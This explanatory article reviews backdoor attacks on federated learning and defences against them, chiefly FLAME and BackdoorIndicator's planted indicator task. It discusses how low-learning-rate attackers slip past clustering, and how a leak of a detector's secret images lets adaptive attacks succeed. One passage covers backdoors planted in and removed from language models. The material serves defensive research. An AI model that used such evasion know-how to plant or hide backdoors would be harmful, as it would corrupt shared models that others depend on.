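# Detecting backdoors with out-of-distribution indicator tasks: how the method works and where it is unstable

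## Backdoors in federated learning and why comparing updates can miss them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed copy, and a central server merges the copies into one. This protects privacy, but the server never sees what a client trained on. A malicious client can exploit that to build a hidden rule, called a backdoor, into the shared model. Most defences look for such clients by comparing the returned copies. In *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), the server instead teaches the model a small extra task on unrelated data, sends the model out, and checks what each client's training has done to that task.

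### A round of training

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. Training runs in rounds. In round t the server picks a random set S of clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is simply a long list of weights. Client k trains that model for a few passes over its own n_k examples, arrives at new weights, and returns them. The server then takes a weighted average:

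$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here n is the total number of examples that the selected clients hold. The result is the global model for the next round. A client's *update* is the difference between the weights it returned and the weights it received.

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks can produce a useless network, but McMahan and colleagues found that it works well when both networks start from the same weights. In federated averaging, all clients in a round start from the same weights.

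Research on backdoors often uses a simpler version that gives every selected client equal weight. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) gives a good reason for this: the server cannot check how much data a client has, so a malicious client could claim a huge dataset to gain influence.

### What a backdoor does

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an attacker makes an image classifier label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, while the model still labels other cars as cars. The racing stripe is the *trigger* and "bird" is the *target class*. A trigger can be a natural feature like the stripe, or a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image.

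The attacker wants the model to stay accurate on its main task, since a visible drop in accuracy would raise suspicion. Testing the model on ordinary photographs therefore does not reveal the backdoor unless the test set happens to contain the trigger, and the server has no information about what the trigger is.

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and *main-task accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. For a detector, the *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of malicious updates that it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign updates, those from honest clients, that it flags.

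Papers in this literature define the same abbreviations differently. Li and Dai use BA for "backdoor accuracy", their name for the attack success rate, so a low BA is good for the defender. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, a later paper that tests the same detector, use BA for "benign accuracy", meaning main-task accuracy, so a high BA is good. Nguyen and colleagues use TPR for the share of flagged models that are malicious. If a detector flags the only malicious client in a round and three of the nine honest ones, its TPR is 100% by the usual definition and 25% by theirs.

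All of this assumes that the server can look at each client's model separately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that some systems use *secure aggregation*, which prevents anyone from inspecting individual updates, so a detector that has to examine clients one by one cannot work there.

### Clients differ, and so do inputs

Honest clients do not all send back similar models, because their data differ. For example, one person may photograph dogs and another trucks. Such data is called *non-IID*, meaning that it is not "independent and identically distributed", as it would be if each client's dataset were a random sample from one common pool.

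Experimenters imitate this situation by dividing a public dataset unevenly among simulated clients. They usually use CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They draw the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. Its parameter α controls how uneven the proportions are, and a smaller α makes the clients differ more. At α = 0.2, a few classes make up most of a typical client's data, while the mixes are noticeably more even at α = 0.9.

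*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data are inputs unlike those of the main task, such as handwritten letters given to a model trained on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" class, so it assigns each letter to one of its ten classes. Before it assigns a class, the network turns the image into a list of numbers. This list can be treated as a point in the model's *feature space*, where images that the network treats as similar lie close together. The class assigned to a letter depends on where its point lies in this space.

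Many image networks contain *batch-normalisation* (BN) layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. During training, these layers use the mean and variance of the current batch of images and keep running averages of both for later use. These running averages, called the BN statistics, change when the training data change. When a returned model is tested, the same weights can therefore score quite differently on a task depending on which BN statistics the tester uses.

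Shifts in batch normalisation (BN) statistics can have a large effect on detection. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a detector that raises each returned model's error on ten clean images and flags models whose error rises unusually far. This process also shifts the BN statistics. When they measured the response with the shifted statistics, backdoors still succeeded 29.0% of the time on average. Restoring a common set of statistics before measuring reduced this to 0.83%.

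### Looking for outliers

Li and colleagues call a method *passive* if the server only inspects the updates clients return and does not alter the model it sends them. Some passive methods measure the straight-line distance between updates. Multi-Krum, for example, selects updates that lie close to their neighbours. Others measure the angle between updates (cosine similarity), or run a clustering algorithm and treat updates outside the main group as suspect. The usual assumption is that learning a backdoor as well as the main task moves a client's weights away from those of the honest majority, which makes the malicious update an outlier. FoolsGold is an exception, since it looks for clients whose updates are unusually similar, on the theory that attackers share a goal.

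FLAME, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, is the passive defence that later papers test most instructively. It works in three steps:

1. It computes the angle between every pair of returned models and looks for one dense cluster containing more than half of them. It discards everything outside that cluster.
2. It shrinks any remaining update that is larger than the median size.
3. It averages what is left and adds random noise, in an amount proportional to that median.

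Nguyen and colleagues designed the first step to remove the malicious models with the strongest effect, and they relied on the noise to eliminate the weaker backdoors that it missed.

Li and Dai tested this by training a CIFAR-10 model with 100 clients, ten in each round, at α = 0.2. One client was malicious and tried to plant a pixel-pattern backdoor. The honest clients trained with a learning rate of 0.05 (this sets how far each training step moves the weights), and Li and Dai varied the malicious client's rate. The last column of the table comes from their runs with no defence.

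| Malicious learning rate | TPR | FPR | Attack success with FLAME | Attack success, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 44.2% | 83.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.055 | 100.0% | 33.6% | 13.0% | 88.1% |

FLAME detects every malicious update at 0.055 but none at 0.01, where the backdoor works better than it would with no defence.

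With ten clients, FLAME's main cluster must contain at least six. If it keeps exactly six and the malicious client is among them, FLAME discards four of the nine honest clients, a false positive rate of 44.4%. If the malicious client is among the four discarded, FLAME discards three of the nine honest clients, or 33.3%. The measured rates are almost exactly these values, so the filter seems to have discarded four clients in nearly every round, whatever the attacker did. The learning rate seems to have affected only whether the attacker was one of the four.

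A defence that rejects honest updates can also help an attacker, because the server gives every accepted update the same weight. If the server accepts ten updates and one is malicious, the malicious update counts for 1/10 of the average. If the defence rejects four of the honest updates, the malicious one counts for 1/6, which is two thirds more. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed the same problem in earlier defences, where removing many honest updates but too few malicious ones raises the malicious share of what remains.

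### Why the malicious client blends in

According to Li and Dai, honest clients with very different data produce widely scattered updates, while a malicious client that changes its weights only a little produces an update near the middle. The malicious update can therefore be closer to an honest update than other honest updates are.

Li and colleagues examined this in a CIFAR-10 run at α = 0.3 with one malicious client among 100. The malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest clients, and their direction was not unusual. The clients that passive methods flagged most often tended to be honest ones with large, variable updates. A client can therefore look like an outlier because its data are unusual, and the shared model may need those data most.

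The two papers disagree on whether more uneven data makes FLAME worse. In the tests by Li and colleagues, where the malicious client used the same learning rate as the honest ones, FLAME's TPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99% at α = 0.9 to 62% at α = 0.3. Li and Dai set the malicious learning rate to 0.055 and found the reverse, with TPR rising from 54.4% at α = 0.9 to 100% at α = 0.2. Neither paper explains the difference, but the pattern suggests that FLAME's performance also depends a good deal on the attacker's training settings, not on α alone.

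FLAME has held up in other tests. *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports that it kept attack success to 14.73% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.2, against a type of backdoor designed to persist. In *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), FLAME detected nearly every malicious update in a test with 20 clients, four of them malicious, at α = 0.5. The malicious clients trained for five passes over the data and the honest clients for two, which probably made the malicious ones easier to detect. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for these attacks, found hidden failures in leading defences but also conditions in which the classical methods suffice.

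Even where FLAME stopped the backdoor, it discarded honest clients too. Abacha and colleagues measured a false positive rate of about 32%. This again fits the cluster arithmetic, since keeping 11 of 20 clients and discarding all four malicious ones means discarding five of the 16 honest ones, or 31%. Average main-task accuracy was also lower with FLAME than with plain averaging, at 83.3% against 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 56.8% against 69.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

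Passive methods have improved since. Abacha and colleagues' FedSurrogate compares only the layers in which clients disagree most, then runs a second check to clear honest clients that were wrongly flagged. It flagged at least 98.8% of malicious updates with an FPR below 10% in all their main tests. Kim and colleagues' detector, which also does not modify the model the server sends out, rejected 95.2% of malicious clients and only 1.65% of honest ones on very uneven data (α = 0.1). But it needs a few clean, labelled images from the main task, which Li and Dai assume the server does not have. It also performed worse on another dataset and network with its settings unchanged, where backdoors succeeded 26.1% of the time. The case against comparing updates is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but a method that works even when malicious clients don't stand out is still clearly appealing.

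*Proactive* detection is an attempt at such a method. The server plants something of its own in the global model before sending it out for training as usual. When the clients return their copies, the server judges each client by what has happened to the planted element.

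## How one planted task affects another in the same model

A server that plants a task in the global model needs to know how a client's training will affect that task, especially if the client trains a backdoor. Li and Dai treated the server's task as a kind of backdoor too, since both teach the model to give unusual inputs a chosen label. They found that a later backdoor's effect on an earlier one depends heavily on whether the two have the same target class.

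### Two backdoors with the same target class

In the central experiment, one party trains a single CIFAR-10 classifier and controls the whole training process, with no clients or server. The classifier is a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network. Backdoor A makes the model assign the target class to cars in front of vertically striped walls. Backdoor B does the same for images with a small pixel pattern.

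The party mixes examples of A into the ordinary training images for a while, then replaces them with examples of B, which has the same target class. In a comparison run, the party removes the examples of A at the same point and continues training on ordinary images alone. Li and Dai tracked how often each model still classified the striped-wall cars as the target class.

At first B seemed to do very little. A's accuracy declined to about zero in the comparison run, and training on B made only a marginal difference. Li and Dai traced this to the BN statistics, the stored mean μ and variance σ² with which a BN layer rescales each signal x:

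$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that striped-wall cars produce a signal of 3 at some point in the network, and that the stored mean and standard deviation there are both 1 while A is in the training data. The next layer then receives about (3 − 1)/1 = 2. If the later training data move the mean to 2.5 and the standard deviation to 1.5, the next layer receives about (3 − 2.5)/1.5 = 0.33, without any change in the weights. A can then look forgotten even though the weights still encode it.

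Li and Dai therefore saved the BN statistics from the last iteration before training on B and restored them whenever they tested A. They applied this correction to both runs. A largely survived in the run with B but still faded quickly in the comparison run, so the difference comes from training on B. Li and Dai call this the maintaining effect, and later work calls it the *coexistence effect*.

### Why training on B might refresh A

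Li and Dai attribute this to a backdoor's inputs being OOD with respect to honest examples of the target class. If the target class is "bird", neither a car in front of a striped wall nor a truck with a pixel pattern in the corner resembles a bird. Training a backdoor adds a rule that assigns "bird" to inputs far from real birds, without changing how the model treats real birds. Ordinary training never uses this rule, so it gradually fades. Training on B uses it again, even though B's trigger looks nothing like A's.

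Calling a striped-wall car OOD stretches the term somewhat, because the image is an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph and is unusual only relative to the target class. A handwritten letter is unusual relative to every class. BackdoorIndicator depends on the model treating the two alike. The experiment with A and B does not test this, since both backdoors used CIFAR-10 images.

Li and Dai acknowledge in a footnote that their observations come from one example and "may not hold for arbitrary backdoor combinations", and they leave a theoretical explanation to future research. Elsewhere they write that the observations "hold true as long as there is a backdoor attempt", but one pair of backdoors cannot support such a broad claim. They also report that the effect is weaker when the main task has more classes, so they use a lower alarm threshold on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

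In *TrojanDam*, a follow-up to BackdoorIndicator, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in the network's neurons. A large network has many neurons that the main task hardly uses, and earlier studies had shown that removing them reduces accuracy only slightly. Honest clients rarely update these redundant neurons, so they do little to overwrite a backdoor that relies on them. Dai and colleagues found that training on OOD images activates redundant neurons too. A backdoor and an OOD task could therefore share part of the network even when their inputs look completely different, but we can't predict from this when one task will preserve the other.

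### Two backdoors with different target classes

In the *Coward* paper, Li and colleagues ran the same kind of sequence with different target classes. They first planted a backdoor that makes the model assign images with a WaNet trigger to class 1. This trigger slightly warps the whole image in a way people hardly notice. They then trained the same ResNet model on a pixel-pattern backdoor aimed at class 0, and switched the BN statistics as Li and Dai had done. The success rate of the WaNet backdoor fell steadily as the model learned the pixel-pattern backdoor.

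Networks tend to forget tasks they are no longer trained on, so a fall alone would be weak evidence that the pixel-pattern backdoor damaged the WaNet backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore compared it with the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model continues its normal training. Fine-tuning also weakened the WaNet backdoor, but clearly less. The extra damage from the pixel-pattern backdoor is the *collision effect*.

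Ordinary training weakened the WaNet backdoor much less than the striped-wall backdoor, which faded quickly in Li and Dai's comparison run. A likely reason is that striped-wall cars are unedited photographs of cars, so every ordinary car in the training data teaches the model to call them cars again. Ordinary data contain no warped images that would contradict the WaNet backdoor. How fast ordinary training erases a planted task therefore seems to depend on the task.

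Li and colleagues also found the collision effect in a small federated system, with ten clients that all took part in every round. In each round, the server planted a watermark by using unrelated images to teach the model to map a trigger to a class. One client trained honestly for 20 rounds, then began to plant a backdoor with a different target class. Its watermark accuracy dropped almost to zero, while that of the other nine clients stayed high. The timing is good evidence that the backdoor caused the drop, because unusual client data would have damaged the watermark from the start.

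Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already observed in *Infighting in the Dark* that backdoors with different targets exclude each other in federated learning. They also observed that inputs containing the backdoors' triggers lie close together in feature space, outside the target classes.

### One region, with one label or competing labels

The *Coward* paper uses one mechanism to explain why some backdoors coexist and others collide. Inputs with many kinds of triggers fall into a shared region of feature space, away from ordinary examples. If two backdoors assign the same class to that region, training on one strengthens the other. If they assign different classes, the later backdoor relabels the region and the earlier one stops working.

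A short calculation for the network's last layer shows how the same overlap can have both effects. Suppose this layer scores each class c by multiplying a weight vector with the image's feature vector z, and then turns the scores into probabilities p_c. Take one training step on an image of backdoor B, with features z_B and target class t. On an image of backdoor A, with features z_A, the score of class c changes by

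$$\Delta s_c(z_A) = \eta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[c=t] - p_c(z_B)\bigr)\,(z_B \cdot z_A)$$

where η is the learning rate and **1**[c=t] equals 1 for the target class and 0 for all others. The last factor measures how much the features of the two images overlap. If it is large and positive, the step raises the score of B's target class on A's images and lowers the score of every other class. That helps A if A has the same target class and harms it otherwise. If the overlap is close to zero, B barely affects A at all. The calculation ignores the way training also changes the features, so it is only an illustration and not the theory that Li and Dai asked for.

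There is some direct evidence for a shared region. Li and colleagues ran federated training on CIFAR-10 without planting an indicator task, then tested the returned models on handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset. The malicious client's model assigned these characters to the attacker's target class at a high rate, although its backdoor was unrelated to handwriting.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, found something similar in language models. They took a model that already contained a backdoor and planted two more, with unrelated trigger phrases and a different fixed response. In the final layer, the model's representations of inputs with the new triggers were close to those of inputs with the old trigger, and far from those of normal text. The new response also tended to overwrite the old one. They then retrained the model to respond normally to the new triggers,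 which also removed most of the original, unknown backdoor. Across their tests, average attack success fell to 4.41%.

This is weaker support than it looks, however, because Lin and colleagues think the inputs cluster because they now produce similar responses. The clustering would then be a result of the overwriting rather than an explanation for it. The overwriting was also incomplete on its own, so they strengthened it by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the representations of their own triggers together.

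*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the best reason to doubt that the labels decide everything. In that study, ten different triggers were put into one CIFAR-10 model. When the model learned all ten together, they worked 98.5% of the time on average with a shared target class and 86.4% with random targets, so most of the backdoors survived competing labels. The triggers also formed separate clusters in feature space, so a network that sees them all at once can evidently divide the region between them.

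The results were very different when the model learned the triggers one after another. A single-pixel trigger worked 91.85% of the time when it was new, 40.95% after the model learned the next trigger, and 2.48% after it learned another. Most of the other early triggers declined too. But one pixel-pattern trigger fell to 45% and then returned to 100% when the model learned a later trigger, probably because the two patterns were similar. Some of the declines may be the artefact that Li and Dai found, if the tests used each model's current BN statistics.

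The order in which triggers are planted and how similar they are therefore matter, as well as the label. Order probably matters because when a model trains on one trigger at a time, its data contains nothing to keep the earlier ones separate. The sequential results are the relevant ones for a detector, because the server always plants its task before the client trains.

### Survival or damage as the alarm

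BackdoorIndicator relies on planted tasks coexisting in the same model, so it flags a client when the server's planted task survives that client's training. Coward instead relies on the tasks colliding, and flags a client whose training damages the server's task.

BackdoorIndicator relies on the principle that a later backdoor can raise the accuracy of an existing one with the same target label. *MARS* (2025), a subsequent defence, describes the principle this way, and Dai and colleagues likewise describe the indicator task as a pseudo-backdoor that a malicious update triggers. Some papers say loosely that backdoors "disrupt" the indicator task, which suggests the opposite effect.

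The server does not know the attacker's target class, so it gives its indicator images random labels from all the classes and then checks only the label with the highest accuracy. Suppose there are 800 indicator images spread evenly over ten labels, and the backdoor is so strong that the client's model assigns all of them to class 0. The model gets the 80 images with label 0 right and the other 720 wrong. Its overall accuracy is only 10%, but its accuracy for label 0 is 100%, so the server flags the client. An honest client whose model still gets 60% of every label right is not flagged, even though it has preserved far more of the task.

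Li and colleagues show a malicious client close to this extreme in one of their case studies of Coward. The client's model assigned both the plain and the watermarked OOD images to the attacker's class. Coexistence and collision can therefore occur in the same model at once, and the detector's result depends on which labels it checks.

The two methods also seem to need opposite things from honest clients. BackdoorIndicator needs honest training to erase the planted task, while Coward needs honest training to preserve it. Their thresholds on CIFAR-10 make this less of a contradiction:

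| Method | Expected from an honest client | Expected from a malicious client | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIndicator | Accuracy falls below 95% for every label | Accuracy stays high for the attacker's target class | Highest per-label accuracy is 95% or more |
| Coward | Watermark accuracy stays above 5% | Watermark accuracy falls close to zero | Watermark accuracy is below 5% |

When honest training reduces a planted task to 60%, the task has faded enough for BackdoorIndicator but is still strong enough for Coward. This comparison is rough because the two methods plant different tasks.

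TrojanDam uses OOD tasks to counteract the backdoor, not to raise an alarm. Its server keeps training new ones into the redundant neurons, and the honest clients' updates carry these tasks into the average.

The same measurement error also causes different mistakes in the two methods, because BackdoorIndicator flags clients whose models retain the planted task, while Coward flags clients whose models lose it. The wrong BN statistics can make a planted task look more faded than it is. That would hide malicious clients in BackdoorIndicator, but it makes honest clients look guilty in Coward. Li and colleagues saw this happen with Coward in their ten-client test, where honest clients struggled to preserve the watermark without the switch of BN statistics. If accuracy on the planted images rises for reasons unrelated to an attack, BackdoorIndicator flags honest clients, while in Coward the rise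 can only make them look more honest.

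## BackdoorIndicator step by step

A later backdoor preserves an earlier one with the same target class. Li and Dai built this coexistence effect into a routine that the server runs in every round. Honest clients need no new software, because they still receive a model of the usual size, train it on their own data and return it.

### Choosing the images and their labels

The server first collects images whose true classes do not occur in the main task. Li and Dai use CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and CIFAR-10 images for CIFAR-100 and EMNIST classifiers. Generated images or random noise can also be used. Handwritten letters are greyscale, so when Li and colleagues tested the method with them, they expanded each image to three colour channels to fit a network built for colour photographs.

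The indicator images' true classes must lie outside the main task. If the server instead used photographs of trucks and gave them random labels from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about one in ten would be labelled "truck". Training on honest clients' truck photographs would reinforce that label, and the server would mistake its survival for a sign of a backdoor. The other labels would tend to fade whether the client was honest or malicious, because both train on ordinary trucks. With OOD images, ordinary training has no examples that directly confirm or contradict the labels.

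Classes with different names can still contain similar images. For example, the buses and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 look much like the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10.

The server then gives each image a label drawn at random from the main task's classes. If $\mathcal{Y}_b$ is the set of those classes and U means that each is equally likely, the indicator dataset is

$$D_o = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}, \qquad y_i \sim U(\mathcal{Y}_b)$$

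The labels must cover every class because the server does not know which class the attacker is targeting. With ten classes, about a tenth of the images are labeled with the target class, whichever it is.

The server could also achieve this by mapping each class of letters to one main-task class and keeping that mapping fixed, as Coward does. With random labels, two nearly identical images can get different labels, so the network has no rule to learn and must memorise the images one by one. New images would have no correct label, so the server has to test the returned models on the same images it trained on. Li and Dai's pseudocode takes the labelled dataset as given at the start of a round, while Li and colleagues describe the labels as random and changing, and attribute some of the method's false alarms to these labels.

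### Training the task into the model

At the start of round t, the server copies the BN means and variances of the global model w_t and sets them aside. These are the main-task statistics, μ_M and σ²_M. It then trains the model on the indicator dataset by minimising

$$L(w) = L_{\text{task}}(w; D_o) + \lambda \,\lVert w - w_t \rVert_2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. For each image it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the assigned label. The loss is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and falls to 0.01 when p is 0.99, so minimising this term makes the model confident in the assigned labels.

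The second term, weighted by λ, penalises distance from the current global model. Only this penalty keeps the model from forgetting the main task while it memorises the indicator images, because the server has no main-task images to mix into the training.

As Li and Dai write it, the penalty uses the unsquared distance, so it pulls the weights back towards w_t with the same force λ however far they have moved. If training runs long enough, the weights settle where the gradient of the cross-entropy has shrunk to length λ. A larger λ stops the model earlier, so it memorizes the indicator images less strongly.

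The result is the indicator model, w_ind. The server also records this model's BN statistics, μ_I and σ²_I, then restores the main-task statistics before broadcasting the model. The indicator task remains in the weights, but the model normalizes its activations with the same statistics as before the task was planted, so it still works well on ordinary images.

Clients update the BN statistics during their own training, but the statistics they return still contain part of the values the server sent, because each one is a running average. In a common setting, each batch of images moves the average a tenth of the way towards that batch's own value. A client with 500 images that makes two passes in batches of 50 processes 20 batches, which leaves 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the starting value. Clients with less data return a larger share of it.

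### Reading the returned models

Client k trains the indicator model and returns weights w^k, so its update is Δ^k = w^k − w_ind. The server copies each returned model for testing and gives the copy the indicator statistics μ_I and σ²_I. Without these statistics, a planted task can look forgotten while the weights still encode it, as happened with the striped-wall backdoor.

The server then runs the indicator images through the copy and computes a separate accuracy for each assigned label j:

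$$\alpha_j = \frac{\text{images with label } j \text{ that the model assigns to } j}{\text{images with label } j}$$

The largest of these values is the client's indicator accuracy. The server accepts the update if this accuracy is below the suspicion threshold and rejects it otherwise. An average over all labels would hide a backdoor that preserves accuracy only for its own target class. The label with the highest accuracy also serves as a guess at the attacker's target class.

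Suppose a CIFAR-10 server uses 800 images, or about 80 per label, and a threshold of 95%. One client's model does best on the label "ship", where it gets 74 of 80 images right (92.5%), so the server accepts the update. Another client's model gets 79 of the 80 images labelled "bird" right (98.75%), so the server rejects the update and names "bird" as the presumed target class. The pseudocode accepts only values below the threshold, so 76 correct images, which is exactly 95%, would also lead to rejection.

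If the server draws every label independently, the group sizes will typically differ from 80 images by eight or nine. In one test of the method, Li and colleagues avoided this variation by assigning each label to exactly a tenth of the images.

With CIFAR-100's hundred classes, the same 800 images leave only about eight per label. Li and Dai use a lower threshold of 85% there, so a model that gets seven of eight images right (87.5%) triggers the alarm, while one that gets six right (75%) passes. At 95%, a model would have to get all eight right to trigger it.

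With so few images, the size of each group matters more. If the draws were independent, about three in ten labels would have six images or fewer. One mistake in six lowers accuracy to 83%, which is too low to trigger the alarm, so these labels trigger it only if the model gets every image right.

The server judges each client separately. FLAME, by contrast, needs a cluster that contains more than half of the clients. The detector of Kim and colleagues compares each client with the median client of the round and always keeps those at or below the median, so it can never reject more than half of the clients. BackdoorIndicator has no such limit, so Li and Dai allow the attacker to control any number of clients in a round. But the server could also reject every client, leaving nothing to average.

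### Averaging the accepted updates

If A is the set of accepted clients, the next global model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_{\text{ind}} + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A} \Delta^k$$

The server averages the clients' original updates, not the test copies, so the indicator statistics do not enter the new global model. Rejection applies only to the current round, so a rejected client starts afresh the next time the server selects it.

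The formula adds the updates to the indicator model, not to the old global model w_t. This is equivalent to averaging the accepted clients' models, so any part of the planted task that the clients did not erase stays in the shared model, which is the starting point for the next round. The penalty in the server's training therefore limits how far the server can move the model in one round, but not how far its changes can add up over hundreds of rounds. The clients' own training has to correct any lasting damage to the main task.

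These are Li and Dai's default settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Size of the indicator dataset | 800 images |
| Indicator training per round | 200 iterations |
| Penalty weight λ | 0.1 |
| Suspicion threshold, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST | 95% |
| Suspicion threshold, CIFAR-100 | 85% |

### Tests of the design

Li and Dai varied several of these settings in runs where the attack began at round 1,200 and lasted 100 rounds. They repeated each run five times and reported averages. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the repeats.

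| λ | TPR | FPR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 20.7% | 76.1% ± 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 96.3% | 19.3% | 81.0% ± 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 95.6% | 22.4% | 84.8% ± 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 18.8% | 86.8% ± 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 97.0% | 14.9% | 86.0% ± 2.2 |

With the penalty at its default of 0.1, main-task accuracy is 84.8%. Without it, accuracy drops to 76.1% and varies widely between runs. The penalty therefore protects the main task while leaving the planted task strong enough to detect backdoors.

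However, the default of λ = 0.1 may not be the best choice. At λ = 0.3, the detector flagged fewer honest clients and did at least as well on the other two measures, though with five runs per setting, some of these differences may be chance. Li and Dai tested no values above 0.3, and a strong enough penalty must prevent the model from learning the indicator task.

Reducing the indicator task's training from the default 200 iterations per round to 10 barely changed the detector's TPR, from 95.6% to 95.0%, and lowered its FPR from 22.4% to 16.0%. One possible reason is that honest clients erase a briefly trained task more easily, while a backdoor still preserves enough of it for the detector to flag the update.

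Li and Dai take this result as evidence that the method needs little computation. The server trains the indicator task once per round, however many clients take part, and then only runs the indicator images through each returned model. The detector of Kim and colleagues instead trains every returned model for 12 steps, or 240 steps with 20 clients. Even so, this lengthened a round by only about 16% compared with plain averaging.

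The effect of swapping BN statistics before the broadcast depends on what the indicator images look like. Li and Dai measured main-task accuracy after planting the task, with and without the swap:

| Indicator images | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| A collection of 300,000 random images | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| EMNIST | 72.7% | 87.0% |
| Random noise | 69.6% | 85.2% |

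The swap makes almost no difference with CIFAR-100 photographs, presumably because they produce internal signals much like those of CIFAR-10 photographs. Letters and noise shift the statistics much further, and leaving the shifted values in place lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points. A server with little information about its clients' data cannot predict whether the swap will matter, so it should always make the swap.

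This table covers only the swap before the broadcast. The evidence for restoring the indicator statistics before the reading comes from the experiment with two backdoors.

### What the server must be able to do

BackdoorIndicator needs little data. Li and Dai assume that the server cannot see the clients' data, does not know how the classes are distributed among the clients, and has no images of its own from the main task.

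BackdoorIndicator requires a server that can test each client's model separately and change the global model before sending it out. Li and colleagues state the same requirements for Coward, whose server has full access to every uploaded model and can change the global model freely.

The server must also keep the indicator data secret. Li and Dai argue that an attacker cannot tune a malicious update against the detection score, because computing the score requires the indicator images and their labels. But the sources they suggest, such as CIFAR-100 and EMNIST, are public, so the secret is only which few hundred images the server picked and which label it gave each one. Every client, including malicious ones, also receives the planted task in the model's weights.

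Kim and colleagues measured how much a leak can weaken their own detector, which also relies on a small private set of images. While the images stayed secret, attackers who adapted to the detector succeeded only 0.37% of the time. Once the attackers had the exact images, the most thorough form of adaptation succeeded 94.91% of the time. The two detectors compute different scores, so these numbers do not apply to BackdoorIndicator, but they show that a defence of this kind can depend mainly on keeping its images secret.

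A server can reduce the risk by changing its images from time to time. Kim and colleagues' detector worked about equally well with each of four independently drawn sets of images, without any change to its settings. BackdoorIndicator should be at least as flexible, because its images need no correct labels and the server retrains the task in every round anyway.

### When secure aggregation hides the updates

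Inspecting individual models is the hardest requirement to meet, because many federated systems exist to protect individual updates. An update can reveal private details about the data behind it, so some systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, two clients agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If their updates are 3 and 5 and the random number is 100, the server receives 103 and −95. Neither number alone reveals a client's update, but they still add up to 8.

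This obstacle arises in practice. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has used secure aggregation to train language models for its Gboard keyboard and text-selection models for Android. The protocol handles models with millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round.

In such a system, the server could still plant the indicator task, because standard secure aggregation does not prevent it from modifying the model (*When the Aggregator Cheats*, 2026). The server could then test the average of all returned models, but if the test flagged a backdoor, the server would not know which client had caused it and could only discard the whole round.

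The reading would also be harder to interpret, and a threshold chosen for single clients would not suit it. Honest clients change the weights in partly different directions, and these changes partly cancel when the server averages them. The averaged model may therefore stay closer to the indicator model than any single client's model does, and preserve more of the planted task even when no attacker is present. A malicious client's contribution also shrinks as the number of clients grows.

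*SAFELearning* (2021) offers a compromise, a secure aggregation protocol that lets the server examine the combined models of random subgroups. If 100 clients form groups of ten and one client is malicious, the server could reject that client's group and keep the other nine, losing nine honest updates along with the malicious one. The server would still have to read a planted task from an average, although ten clients dilute a backdoor much less than a hundred do.

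Another option is to inspect the individual models where the server's operator cannot see them. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *CrowdGuard* (2022) uses enclaves on the server and on the clients' devices. The server's enclave sends the returned models to the clients' enclaves, which check them against the clients' private data and report back. The server then removes the models that the reports identify as poisoned and averages the rest.

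BackdoorIndicator could in principle run with an enclave only on the server, since its test needs no client data. The enclave would hold the indicator images, test each returned model and release only the average of the accepted models. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an architecture that could support this. The architecture combines enclaves with open-source server code, so outsiders can verify how the server handles the clients' contributions.

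Verification also raises a problem, because a client that wants protection from a dishonest server has good reason to object when the server secretly trains something extra into the model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* is about servers that plant backdoors themselves, and an indicator task looks much the same from the outside. One solution would be to publish the planting code, including the penalty and the rule for drawing labels, while the enclave picks the images and keeps them secret. Clients could then check what kind of task the server plants without learning enough to defeat it.

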